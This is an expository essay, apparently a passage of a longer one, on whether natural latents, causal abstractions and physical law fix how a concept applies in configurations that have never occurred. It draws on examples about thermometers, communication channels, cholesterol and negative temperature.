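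Bob's model is the same except that each thermometer has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a worthless number. Given the same two readings, he concludes that one thermometer has failed. He then thinks the temperature is equally likely to be close to 300 or close to 400, and almost certainly not 350. On ordinary days the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to any event differ by only about two in a million.

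So each agent's expectations settle what that agent would conclude. Those conclusions come from assumptions about rare noise that years of normal readings would hardly affect. Neither conclusion follows from the conditions for a natural latent, because either agent could attach a different label to widely separated readings and the average errors would barely change.

### Tiny mixtures

So far we have assumed that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities almost exactly. Real agents won't agree that closely, so the theorem would be more useful if approximate agreement guaranteed approximately equal latents. Wentworth and Lorell show in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that approximate agreement, as measured by KL divergence, does not guarantee this.

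Their example is a communication channel that carries a million bits. X1 is the input and X2 the output. If the channel works, the output equals the input. If it is broken, the output is random and independent of the input. Alice is nearly certain that it works and Bob is nearly certain that it is broken, but each gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a million billion, to the other's hypothesis:

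Alice's distribution = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) × working + 2⁻⁵⁰ × broken

Bob's distribution = 2⁻⁵⁰ × working + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) × broken

Both agents give every input–output pair a positive probability. If the output matches the input, as Alice expects, her probability for the pair is about 2⁵⁰ times Bob's. For a typical pair that doesn't match, Bob's probability is about 2⁵⁰ times hers. The base-2 logarithm of each ratio is about 50, so the divergence between the agents is about 50 bits in each direction.

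For Alice, the message itself is an approximate natural latent because it mediates exactly between input and output, and the output almost always reveals it. For Bob, the empty latent, which never varies, is one because input and output are almost independent. In both cases the error is at most about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, which the post rounds to 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits about the observables, while Bob's contains none.

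The example also works at other sizes. With an N-bit channel and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N × 2⁻ᴹ and the divergence is about M bits. If 2ᴹ is much larger than N, the errors are negligible, but N can still be exponentially larger than M, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

Giving rare cases a small positive probability may not be enough to define a concept for them. Alice and Bob both give every case some probability, including the cases the other considers normal. They still end up with unrelated concepts, because each person's latent depends almost entirely on the cases that person considers typical.

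Several commenters under the post doubted that this is a defect. One imagined a short paper that decides between two rival theories of brain activity. The paper conveys few bits, but researchers may rightly reorganize all their concepts after reading it. Another compared the effect to a phase change, where a small shift in conditions produces a different kind of system. A further suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep separate sets of concepts for the working channel and the broken one, along with a probability for each hypothesis, and would never derive one latent from the whole mixture.

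These replies are persuasive about the channel, since a working channel and a broken one require different concepts. They help less with the unevenly heated gas. An agent who keeps a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis needs a concept of temperature for the hypothesis that the portions of the gas differ, and nothing so far determines what that concept should be.

### Resampling as a partial repair

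Wentworth and Lorell partly fix this problem by choosing the latent with a fixed procedure. They draw a new value for each observable from its distribution given all the others, and take the collection of new values as the latent. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* calls the result "competitively optimal", meaning that its errors are within some bound of those of any best approximate natural latent.

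In the channel example, Alice's resampled latent nearly always contains the message, and Bob's nearly always contains noise. These latents still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal about the observables. But Alice and Bob now disagree mainly about which values of the latent will come up. They agree, to within about 100 bits on average, about what a given value implies for the observables.

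An addition to the post extends this to any two distributions over the same variables. The bound grows with the number of variables, and the addition describes it as mediocre. According to the addition, one can often work with only a few variables at a time, and a better proof should reduce the factor.

Resampling also gives a definite rule for mismatched pairs. At (1,3), the new value of X1 comes from its distribution given X2 = 3, so it is 3 or 4. The new value of X2 comes from its distribution given X1 = 1, so it is 1 or 2. The latent records that one observable indicates low and the other high, without resolving the conflict. With two observables, this works even if (1,3) has probability zero, because 1 and 3 each occur separately.

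The rule has limits. With three observables, drawing a new X1 requires its distribution given the values of both X2 and X3, which is undefined if those two values never occur together. A distribution conditioned on a single new value, such as X1 = 5, is also undefined. The conditions for a natural latent also don't require resampling.

A separate claim about resampling failed because of very improbable outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, argued that a resampled latent has a redundancy error at most nine times that of the original. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample with a ratio above ten, and then one in which the ratio grows without limit. In such examples, almost all the probability lies on a single outcome. The proof assumed that when two distributions are nearly equal, the ratio between their probabilities for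 any outcome is close to one. This is false when both probabilities are tiny but one is several times the other. So outcomes that hardly affect the errors can still invalidate a bound on their ratio.

Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, recovered the result with a different measure of error. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, and it never exceeds 1 bit. Alice and Bob's views of the channel are almost 1 bit apart by this measure, so they don't count as close in the first place. This fits the intuition that the two agents live in very different worlds.

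Switching from KL to Jensen–Shannon divergence makes unrealized configurations matter even less, though. The original four-value distribution gives mismatched pairs probability zero, and the modified version gives them one chance in a million. The KL divergence between the two is infinite in one direction, because pairs that are possible under the modified version have zero probability under the original. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is half a millionth of a bit.

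Wentworth and Lorell also consider building the theory around a single true distribution that both agents try to approximate. If that distribution records how often things actually happen, it again assigns zero probability to cases that never occur.

### Learning and agreement

Evidence from using the channel would settle Alice and Bob's dispute about it. Suppose the channel either always works or never does, and they use it once. If the output matches the input in all million places, the match is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times more likely under Alice's hypothesis than under Bob's. This far outweighs his initial odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 against her hypothesis.

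The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). It concerns two agents who observe the same endless sequence of events and update by the rules of probability. If the second agent gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability for the first, then the first agent is certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink towards zero.

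The theorem concerns the probabilities of future events. Two agents can agree about those while disagreeing completely about what would follow if a particular event occurred, so the theorem does not guarantee agreement about rare cases.

For example, suppose a lamp always turns the same colour, either red or green, whenever X1 and X2 are mismatched. Alice is 99% sure that the colour is red, and Bob is 99% sure that it is green. Each gives the other colour the remaining 1%, so the condition of the theorem holds. Each also gives probability 1/2 to mismatches never happening, and 1/2 to mismatches happening on some unknown fraction of days, with every fraction equally likely.

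After n days without a mismatch, both agents give a probability of 1/(n + 2) that one will ever occur. Their probabilities for any future event can differ by at most 98% of this probability, so after a thousand days the difference is below one in a thousand. Their opinions have merged, as the theorem implies. But Alice is still 99% sure that the lamp would turn red in a mismatch, and Bob is still 99% sure that it would turn green. A single mismatch would settle the question, but they will keep disagreeing if none ever occurs.

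In game theory, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) describes outcomes in which all players have correct beliefs about the moves they observe but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. In one example, each of the first two of three players can continue or stop. If both continue, the game ends before the third player moves. If either stops, the third player chooses between left and right without knowing who stopped. Left rewards the first player for stopping, and right rewards the second.

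The first player continues because they expect the third to choose right, and the second continues because they expect the third to choose left. At least one of them is wrong, but they cannot learn this from what they see, because the third player never gets to choose. With suitable rewards, no shared belief would lead both to continue. Their disagreement therefore prevents the case from arising, and they lack evidence about it partly because of what they believe about it.

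Players can break such a pattern by experimenting. Fudenberg and Levine's *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, also from 1993, shows that long-lived, very patient players try unfamiliar moves often enough to correct the mistakes that would upset the equilibrium. This works only if the unrealized move is available and worth trying.

Unlike the lamp and the third player's choice, the label of a mismatched pair cannot be observed. Alice and Bob might agree on the colour of the lamp, how quickly heat would flow between the portions and every other consequence of a mismatch, yet label it using different observables. No bet could reveal this difference, because none of the facts that would decide a bet depend on it.

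### Program length in place of probability

The Solomonoff version of natural latents, which is based on program length, doesn't require agents to assign similar probabilities, but it does require them to have the same data. Wentworth regards it as one way around the agreement condition's lack of robustness. It is named after Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed a prediction method that gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express.

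Write K(s | t) for the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string s when it receives the string t as input. The data are now two long strings, x1 and x2, and the latent Λ is a string too. Redundancy says that each data string is almost enough to produce the latent:

K(Λ | x1) ≤ ε and K(Λ | x2) ≤ ε

Mediation says that, with the latent as input, one can't save much by compressing the two data strings together:

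K(x1, x2 | Λ) ≥ K(x1 | Λ) + K(x2 | Λ) − ε

The argument for translation carries over. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, a short program can turn Λ into Λ′. Its length is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors, up to terms that grow only logarithmically with the length of the data.

Suppose the data consist of a million matching pairs from the four-value example. The latent is the string of a million labels. One short program can produce it from x1, and another can produce it from x2. Both programs print the same string, so Alice and Bob have the same latent even if she follows X1 and he follows X2. The string contains labels only for the pairs in the data, so it has no label for (1,3).

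If one of the million pairs is mismatched, the two label strings differ in one place. A program that produces Alice's labels from x2 must include the location of that exception, and specifying one place among a million takes about 20 bits. Both strings therefore remain approximately natural, with an error of 20 bits out of a million. This matches the earlier allowance of 0.00002 bits per pair, which also comes to about 20 bits over a million pairs.

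Solomonoff's method goes beyond the data when an agent uses it to predict. It gives a positive weight to every program that fits the data, including programs that continue the label string in different ways after a mismatched pair. The weight halves with each additional bit of length, so an agent might use the shortest program to extend the concept.

The length of a program depends on the language. For any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c such that the shortest programs for any string differ in length by at most c bits, because c bits are enough to translate one language into the other. With a million bits of data, a constant of a few hundred bits makes little difference to how well a latent satisfies the conditions.

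The choice between "follow X1" and "follow X2" depends heavily on the language used to describe the rules. They are equally complicated in any language that treats the two observables alike. Alice's rule is simpler in a language with a shorter command for reading X1, and Bob's is simpler in one with a shorter command for reading X2. An advantage of only 10 bits makes one rule about a thousand times as probable as the other. More data in which X1 and X2 match can't reduce that advantage, because both rules fit such data equally well.

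## Does causal structure carry an abstraction beyond what has occurred?

Causal structure can carry an abstraction to configurations that have never occurred only if someone chooses which effects the abstraction should predict and the causal mechanisms still hold in those configurations. Data from configurations that have occurred can't by themselves show that the mechanisms still hold in new ones.

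A defender of natural abstractions has a reason to turn to causes, because probabilities alone left so many rules tied. The argument runs as follows:

1. The world contains causal mechanisms, such as the way heat moves through a gas.
2. A mechanism fixes what would happen under any setting of its inputs, including settings that never occur.
3. A good abstraction summarizes mechanisms, not the frequencies with which they happen to produce each configuration.
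4. A good abstraction therefore applies to unrealized configurations.

### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation specifies how a variable gets its value from its causes. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. B1 and B2 equal 1 when the bulbs are on, and L equals 1 when the room is light:

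B1 = E1

B2 = E2

L = 1 if B1, B2 or E3 is 1, and 0 otherwise

The three E variables are background conditions whose causes lie outside the model. E3, for example, could be daylight through the window. A context is a complete setting of these conditions, and a probability distribution over contexts gives a distribution over everything else in the model.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, it replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Removing the first bulb, for example, replaces B1 = E1 with B1 = 0 but doesn't change the equation for L. A causal model therefore implies a distribution for each intervention, while an ordinary statistical model implies only one. Rubenstein and colleagues also give each model a list of allowed interventions. In their room, people can remove the bulbs but can't cover the window.

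In the toy gas, for example, suppose a heater has a cold and a hot setting, and each portion of gas takes its temperature from the heater. The two portions then always match. But someone could hold a flame to the first portion while the heater is on cold. This replaces only the equation for X1, so X2 stays cold and the model yields a mismatched pair.

The same frequencies would arise if the heater set X1's temperature and X1 set X2's. Heating X1 would then heat X2 too, so no intervention on X1 alone could produce a mismatch. The two models predict the same configurations when the heater is the source of heat, but different effects from the flame.

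If "the temperature of the gas" means the heater's setting, the first model gives even a mismatched pair a label, but the label depends on how the mismatch came about. When X1 is hot and X2 is cold, the label is "cold" if someone heated X1 and "hot" if someone cooled X2. So a latent defined as a hidden cause has a value after every intervention, but the observables alone don't always determine that value.

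### Maps that commute with interventions

To get such a rule, one can ask for a summary that behaves correctly under interventions. This is the idea of causal abstraction. It starts from a detailed causal model and a summary model, with a map τ (tau) that converts each detailed state into a summary state. A second map, ω (omega), converts each allowed intervention i on the detailed model into an intervention on the summary. Rubenstein and colleagues call the summary an exact transformation if, for every allowed i,

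τ applied to P(detailed state | do(i)) = P(summary state | do(ω(i)))

Here "do" marks an intervention. Intervening on the detailed model and then summarizing the result must give the same distribution as summarizing first and then intervening on the summary. In mathematical terms, the map commutes with the interventions.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with an election. A campaign can air either or both of two advertisements to 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. Within a group, the advertisements change every voter's probability of voting "yes" in the same way. A summary of the election keeps only the number of "yes" votes in each group and the winner. The predicted effect of the first advertisement is the same whether one works out all 99 votes and counts them or uses only the group totals. This agreement holds only for interventions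 on the advertisements. Forcing the third voter to vote "yes", for example, has no clear counterpart in the summary.

An exact transformation has to work for only one distribution over contexts, which is a very weak requirement. Beckers and Halpern show this with two unrelated models. They allow no interventions on either model and give one context in each a probability of 1. The map τ sends every state of one model to the single state that occurs in the other. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, so a model of an election could count as a summary of a model of a gas.

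They trace the problem to configurations without positive probability. If no allowed intervention gives a summary state positive probability, the summary model can be arbitrary there. Natural latents have the same gap. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a related example: rearranging the values that a map assigns to equally probable states still gives an exact transformation, even if the result has no causal interpretation.

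Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to require that the map work for every distribution over contexts, which they call a uniform transformation. "Every distribution" includes one that puts all its weight on a single context that has never occurred, so success in common cases can't compensate for failure in a rare one. They prove that the requirement is equivalent to a condition without any probabilities. There must be a map τ* from detailed contexts to summary contexts such that, for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

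τ(detailed outcome in u under i) = summary outcome in τ*(u) under ω(i)

The defender's argument depends on this uniform version, because an abstraction that fits only the realized distribution over contexts is as underdetermined as those in the earlier sections, even if its definition mentions causes.

Under a uniform transformation, the summary model can still contain states that no detailed state maps to. Beckers and Halpern add a switch that is always on to a summary model, and let everything behave arbitrarily if the switch is off. The summary still meets the definition because no detailed state maps to "off". They therefore also require every summary state to correspond to at least one detailed state.

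Even then, some combinations of summary values may be impossible. Suppose each pixel in a 100 by 100 grid is black or white, and the summary gives the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Each count can be anything from 0 to 5,000, but the halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. No arrangement of pixels has 5,000 black pixels in the upper half and none in the left half, so the abstraction has no case to describe for that pair of counts.

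### Total cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines use cholesterol to show how a summary can depend on the mix of its ingredients. In their hypothetical case, researchers find that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower total cholesterol. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

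With invented coefficients, suppose that each unit of LDL adds one unit of risk and each unit of HDL removes one:

risk = LDL − HDL + other causes

The effect of raising total cholesterol by one unit then depends on what the added unit contains:

| LDL to HDL in the added unit | LDL added | HDL added | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1:3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

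Researchers who had only seen the first mix would conclude that total cholesterol is harmful, and those who had only seen the third would conclude that it is protective. Rubenstein and colleagues report that real experiments, which changed patients' total cholesterol through diet, conflicted in this way. Some found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite.

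The case also connects causal abstraction to natural latents. Suppose that everyone has LDL and HDL in a ratio of exactly 3:1, and treat the two as observables. Each determines the other, so total cholesterol satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly. Adding the two, multiplying LDL by 4/3, and multiplying HDL by 4 all give the same total. Half the total equals LDL minus HDL, so the total predicts the risk perfectly.

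For a person with 1 unit of LDL and 3 of HDL, a combination that never occurs, addition gives a total of 4, the LDL rule gives 1.33 and the HDL rule gives 12. Half the sum is 2, but the structural equation puts cholesterol's contribution to this person's risk at −2. The conditions for a natural latent don't favour any of these formulas over the others. The structural equation favours LDL minus HDL, which predicts the risk for every mix, while none of the versions of the total does.

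Sums can be good causal summaries in other cases. Beckers and Halpern review an example in which many causes affect many outcomes, and the summary keeps only the average of the causes and the average of the outcomes. This works because every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes, so it doesn't matter how much each cause contributes to the average. LDL and HDL don't meet this requirement because their effects are +1 and −1.

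Spirtes and Scheines use probabilities in their version. LDL is high in 40% of people and HDL in 20%, independently, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if the high one is LDL and 0.1 if it is HDL. Among people with medium cholesterol, 61% would therefore have heart disease. If LDL were high in 20% of people and HDL in 40%, that rate would fall to 29%, even though no mechanism had changed.

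Spirtes and Scheines list some honest answers about the effect of setting someone's total cholesterol to medium, such as giving both probabilities or replying "can't tell". A single number would mislead, yet a randomized trial would produce one. That number would depend on how the particular drug or diet changed LDL and HDL, and nothing in the trial would show this dependence.

They then alter the example so that heart disease has a probability of 0.3 whichever kind is high. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, but it still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, which depends only on HDL. Whether the total is a good abstraction therefore depends on both the mechanisms and the effect in question.

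### Finding out what a mechanism would do

A mechanism may fix what would happen at every setting of its inputs without anyone being able to find out. Researchers who estimate causal effects from data usually assume a condition called positivity. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* defines it as follows: for every combination of confounders, people must have some chance of receiving each level of the exposure. (An exposure is a treatment or another supposed cause, and confounders are characteristics that affect both the exposure and the outcome.)

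The condition can fail because a combination is impossible or because a possible combination happens to be missing from the data. A person born without a uterus, for example, can't have a hysterectomy, so the causal effect is undefined in that case.

For example, suppose that doctors have only ever given a drug in doses of up to 10 milligrams. Two equations fit all their results:

Equation A: effect = 2 × dose

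Equation B: effect = 2 × dose up to 10 milligrams, and 20 for any higher dose

At 20 milligrams, equation A predicts an effect of 40 and equation B predicts 20. Treating another million patients with the usual doses wouldn't help us choose between them.

An appendix to *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* describes a similar case. Each patient starts with a score of 0 or 1, treatment adds 1 to the score, and no patient in the observed group receives treatment. The rule "an untreated patient keeps the initial score, and a treated patient ends with 0" is correct with probability 1 in that group. If everyone then receives treatment, the true scores are 1 and 2, so the rule is wrong for every patient. The "with probability 1" clause in redundancy likewise allows a rule to be wrong in situations that never occur.

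Causal theory usually assumes that the needed knowledge is available. Spirtes and Scheines assume that someone can set variables even to values with probability zero in the population. Calculating the result requires the probability of each effect given its causes at those values, which frequencies in the population don't determine.

When some doses are missing from the data, statisticians can restrict the question or add assumptions. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) keeps the original relationship between dose and response only where the data support it adequately. *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (2024) instead estimates how steeply the response changes near the observed data and adds up these slopes to reach any dose, which requires extra conditions. *Augmented Weighted Estimators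 Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation to Causal inferences* states that extrapolation assumes the same outcome model holds inside and outside the region where positivity holds, which is the point on which equations A and B differ.

Some gaps are harder to extrapolate across than others. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* describes a model that researchers develop on adults and then apply to teenagers. If the model treats age as a number, fifteen falls on a scale it already uses, so it can produce a prediction for a fifteen-year-old, and the prediction may be right. But a new tumour location has no place on a familiar scale. If location is an input and the original hospital never treated tumours in a certain part of the throat, the model can't make any prediction for patients who have them.

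The defender can reply that none of this affects whether the concept applies, because a dose of 20 milligrams would have some effect even if nobody knows what it is. This improves on the earlier position, in which Alice labeled (1,3) by X1, Bob labeled it by X2, and neither could be mistaken. Now, if Alice believes equation A and Bob believes equation B, at least one of them is wrong, and a single high dose would show who. But the natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about convergence, and Alice and Bob have not converged despite sharing the same data.

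### Agents that adapt to many changes

How an agent acts when conditions change could also be evidence that it knows the mechanisms. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well with a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

Their agent makes one decision and receives a payoff, called its utility, which depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Regret is the best achievable expected utility minus the agent's expected utility. The environment consists of variables that can each take finitely many values. It can change through local interventions, which alter a variable's value without regard to the values of the others. Examples are setting X1 to 3 and adding 1 to the value X1 would have had. The environment can also change through random mixtures of such interventions.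 The agent knows which change has taken place, but it can't practise under the new conditions.

According to the theorem, for almost all such environments, the agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal relations and probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, its decisions still determine an approximate model, though this model may miss some weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, someone with the causal model can work out good decisions under all these interventions.

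*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a related workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, gives an example of how decisions can reveal probabilities. An agent guesses whether a variable A is 0 or 1 and earns 1 point if it is right. Another variable, B, may cause A. When someone sets B to 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7.

Suppose an experimenter sets B to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets A to 1 directly. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. Its expected points are

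guessing 0: 0.7q

guessing 1: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

The two are equal when q = 5/7, so an optimal agent changes its guess at that point. An observer who sees where the guess changes can solve for the probability 0.7. Setting B to 1 makes A equal to 1 with probability 0.9. If the experimenter mixes this intervention with one that sets A directly to 0, the guess changes at q = 5/9. The recovered probabilities of A differ between the two settings of B, so B is a cause of A. The full proof works back from the utility in this way, first to its causes and then to their causes.

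The assumed changes include setting variables to combinations of values that have never occurred together, such as X1 to 1 and X2 to 3. They also include setting a variable to a value it has never taken, as long as that value is on its list of possible values. For example, Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a coin that always lands heads until a mixture of interventions makes it show tails a third of the time. The theorem does not cover changes that add new variables to the environment.

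This breadth makes the theorem less helpful to the defender than it looks. The theorem assumes that the agent already performs well in configurations that have never occurred, and concludes that such an agent has the right causal model. It gives no reason to think that experience of realized configurations would produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. In one of their examples, a learner has the exact joint distribution of some features and labels but can't tell which cause which, so it needs further data or assumptions to adapt to changes in either.

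They do cite one suggestive experiment, in which researchers trained a neural network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. So the network had learned something that carried over to unfamiliar boards, though the rules of the game were fixed.

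The original theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to decisions that do, such as those of a robot moving through a factory. The workshop version still assumes optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions. It also assumes that the observer knows the complete list of variables and the utility function.

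Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. They show that an agent that can achieve many sequences of goals must have learned the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. If such a transition has probability P, and the agent can handle sequences of up to n goals with a failure rate δ relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

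√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of one in a million, even a perfect agent with sequences of 101 goals has an error bound of about 0.00014, or 140 times the probability itself. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take sequences of about two million goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn some improbable transitions. They also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, so the theorem doesn't cover configurations that no action can bring about.

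Work from 2026 weakens other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) concerns agents that see only part of their environment, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) focuses on agents' memories rather than their decisions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case limit on regret with a limit on average regret over a set of test goals. From an agent that meets this limit, one can recover approximately how each action affects the state of the environment, but not, in general, how the parts of a state affect one another at a single time. The two portions of the gas are parts of one state, so this result doesn't settle whether one heats the other or the heater sets the temperature of both.

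### Labels that follow from effects

The best surviving version of the causal argument requires Alice and Bob to agree on more than the original theory did. They must agree on the probabilities of the observables and of some chosen effect, both under every allowed intervention and without intervention. They can then give two configurations the same label exactly when both lead to the same distribution of that effect. This labeling is the coarsest summary that keeps all the information about the effect, and it is unique up to the names of the labels. It covers every configuration that an allowed intervention can produce.

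Suppose, in the four-value example, that a lamp turns red for low pairs and green for high ones. If it turns red at (1,3), the pair is low. If it turns yellow, the pair gets a third label, and "neither" becomes a discovery rather than a convention. The symmetry between "follow X1" and "follow X2" disappears, because the lamp's wiring need not respond to X1 and X2 in the same way. Alice and Bob could test their labels by producing the pair and checking the lamp.

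Predicting the lamp's colour for (1,3) before anyone has produced that pair requires an assumption about the wiring. One might assume that the fundamental laws of physics hold everywhere, or that X1 and X2 contribute separately to the colour. Either assumption could justify a prediction, but it can't come from the record of matching pairs.

The labels also depend on the choice of effect. Suppose there is also a buzzer that sounds for high pairs, and that the lamp responds only to X1 and the buzzer only to X2. At (1,3) the lamp is red, which goes with "low", but the buzzer sounds, which goes with "high", so a summary that has to predict both devices needs a separate label for this pair. The number of labels grows as more effects are included, and with enough effects each of the sixteen pairs has its own label and the summary no longer groups any pairs together.

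The unevenly heated gas is similar. Someone predicting whether wax will melt at the right-hand end needs the temperature there, while someone predicting what temperature the gas will settle at once the heating stops needs something closer to an average. At equilibrium both can use the same number, but in the heated gas they could agree on every mechanism and still need different numbers.

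## Does physical law say how a concept applies in states that have never existed?

Physical law gives every possible state a value for some quantities, such as energy. But it doesn't determine which quantity a word like "temperature" or "mass" refers to in states where quantities that normally agree have different values.

A defender of natural abstractions might turn to physics because its fundamental laws are supposed to hold in every state that can exist, including states that have never occurred. A concept written in physical terms should then have a value in all these states, whatever probability anyone gives them. Doctors, by contrast, could not tell from the doses they had already tried what a higher dose would do.

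### Energy and temperature

A microstate is a complete description of a physical system, down to the position and velocity of every molecule. Energy is a function of the microstate, found by adding the molecules' kinetic energies to the energy due to the forces between them. This works for any arrangement, so the unevenly heated gas has an energy even if no such gas has ever existed.

Temperature is different. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, describes it as the one parameter that determines whether two systems can enter thermal equilibrium without changing. In statistical physics, it is the T in a probability distribution. For a system in equilibrium with its surroundings,

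probability of a microstate with energy E ∝ exp(−E / kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies. A single microstate has no probability distribution of its own, so someone has to say which other microstates the system might equally well have been in.

Suppose a thin wall divides a gas into two halves with equal numbers of atoms, one at 300 kelvin and the other at 400. If the gas is ideal, its total energy is the same as if it were at 350 kelvin throughout. "The temperature of the gas" could mean several things:

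- the temperature that both halves will reach once heat has flowed through the wall, which is 350 kelvin
- the temperature they would reach if an ideal engine used the difference between them to do work, which is √(300 × 400), or about 346 kelvin, because some of the energy leaves as work
- the average of the two thermometer readings, which is 350 kelvin
- nothing at all, because the gas isn't in equilibrium.

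The average reading matches the eventual temperature only because the two halves have the same number of atoms. If the hot half had twice as many atoms as the cold half, the average reading would still be 350 kelvin, but the gas would settle at about 367. The laws of physics give all these numbers but don't determine which of them, if any, is "the" temperature.

One could instead define temperature by the average kinetic energy of the molecules, which does have a value in every microstate. Norton objects that this definition works only in special cases and fails for heat radiation, for example. The definition also needs a rule for motion that the molecules share. Nitrogen in a tank on an airliner flying at 250 metres per second has extra kinetic energy equivalent to about 70 kelvin, though the flight doesn't warm the gas. One can subtract the tank's motion, but in a turbulent gas the amount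 to subtract depends on the size of the region one averages over.

### Temperatures below zero

In 1951 the physicists Edward Purcell and Robert Pound created a state with a negative temperature, on the usual definition, in the atomic nuclei of a lithium fluoride crystal. According to *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013), they were apparently the first to use the idea of negative temperature. Each nucleus has a spin, which makes it a tiny magnet. Its energy is low when it points along a magnetic field and high when it points against it. Purcell and Pound reversed the field faster than the nuclei could follow, which left most of them in high-energy states.

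An ordinary gas can't reach such a state because its molecules can always move faster, so its energy has no upper limit. The spins' energy does have an upper limit, which they reach when they all point against the field.

Suppose a system has 100 spins, each with two states separated by an energy e. A spin in the higher-energy state is excited. Entropy here measures how many arrangements are available to the system, and the temperature T follows from it, since 1/T is the entropy gained per unit of added energy. There are two ways to count the arrangements. Both use W(n), the number of ways to choose which n of the 100 spins are excited.

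Boltzmann's entropy = k ln W(n)

Gibbs's entropy = k ln [W(0) + W(1) + … + W(n)]

Boltzmann's entropy counts the arrangements with exactly the given energy, while Gibbs's counts those with that energy or less. Using the entropy gained with the last excitation, Boltzmann's version gives

kT = e / [ln W(n) − ln W(n − 1)]

and Gibbs's version replaces each W with the corresponding sum.

With 10 spins excited, W(10) is 9.1 times W(9). The natural logarithm of 9.1 is 2.208, so kT is 0.453e. The sum of W up to 10 is 9.22 times the sum up to 9, which gives a kT of 0.450e, so the two temperatures differ by only 0.6%.

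With 75 spins excited, the number of arrangements, W(75), is only 26/75 of W(74). The logarithm of that ratio is −1.059, so Boltzmann's kT is about −0.94e. Gibbs's sum grows with every added excitation, but the 75th increases it by only 1.9 parts in ten million, so his kT is about +5.2 million e.

| Spins excited | kT from Boltzmann's entropy | kT from Gibbs's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.453e | 0.450e |
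| 25 | 0.899e | 0.880e |
| 50 | 50.5e | 6.27e |
| 51 | −50.5e | 7.41e |
| 75 | −0.944e | 5.2 million e |

Boltzmann's temperature jumps from a large positive number to a large negative one as the share of excited spins passes one half. Around that point extra energy hardly changes the entropy, so 1/T passes smoothly through zero and T passes through infinity. A system at a negative temperature is therefore hotter than one at any positive temperature. If the sample with 75 excited spins touches an equal sample with 10, the 85 excitations spread out until each sample has about 42.5, so energy flows from the sample at −0.94e to the one at 0.453e.

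### The dispute over the two entropies

Physicists argued about these definitions after Braun and colleagues reported in 2013 that they had produced negative temperatures in the motion of atoms, not just in their spins. *In defence of negative temperature* (2015) argues that the system must have had a negative temperature, because it was stable and did not implode.

Dunkel and Hilbert rejected this conclusion in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* and then in *Nature Physics* in 2014. They argued that negative temperatures come from using Boltzmann's entropy, which they considered inconsistent with the differential relations that define thermodynamic quantities. They preferred Gibbs's entropy because it never gives a negative temperature, even when energy has an upper limit. It also gave reasonable values for quantities such as heat capacity in every exactly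 computable case they knew. *In defence of negative temperature* disputes the charge of inconsistency and argues that both entropies must obey the same consistency relation.

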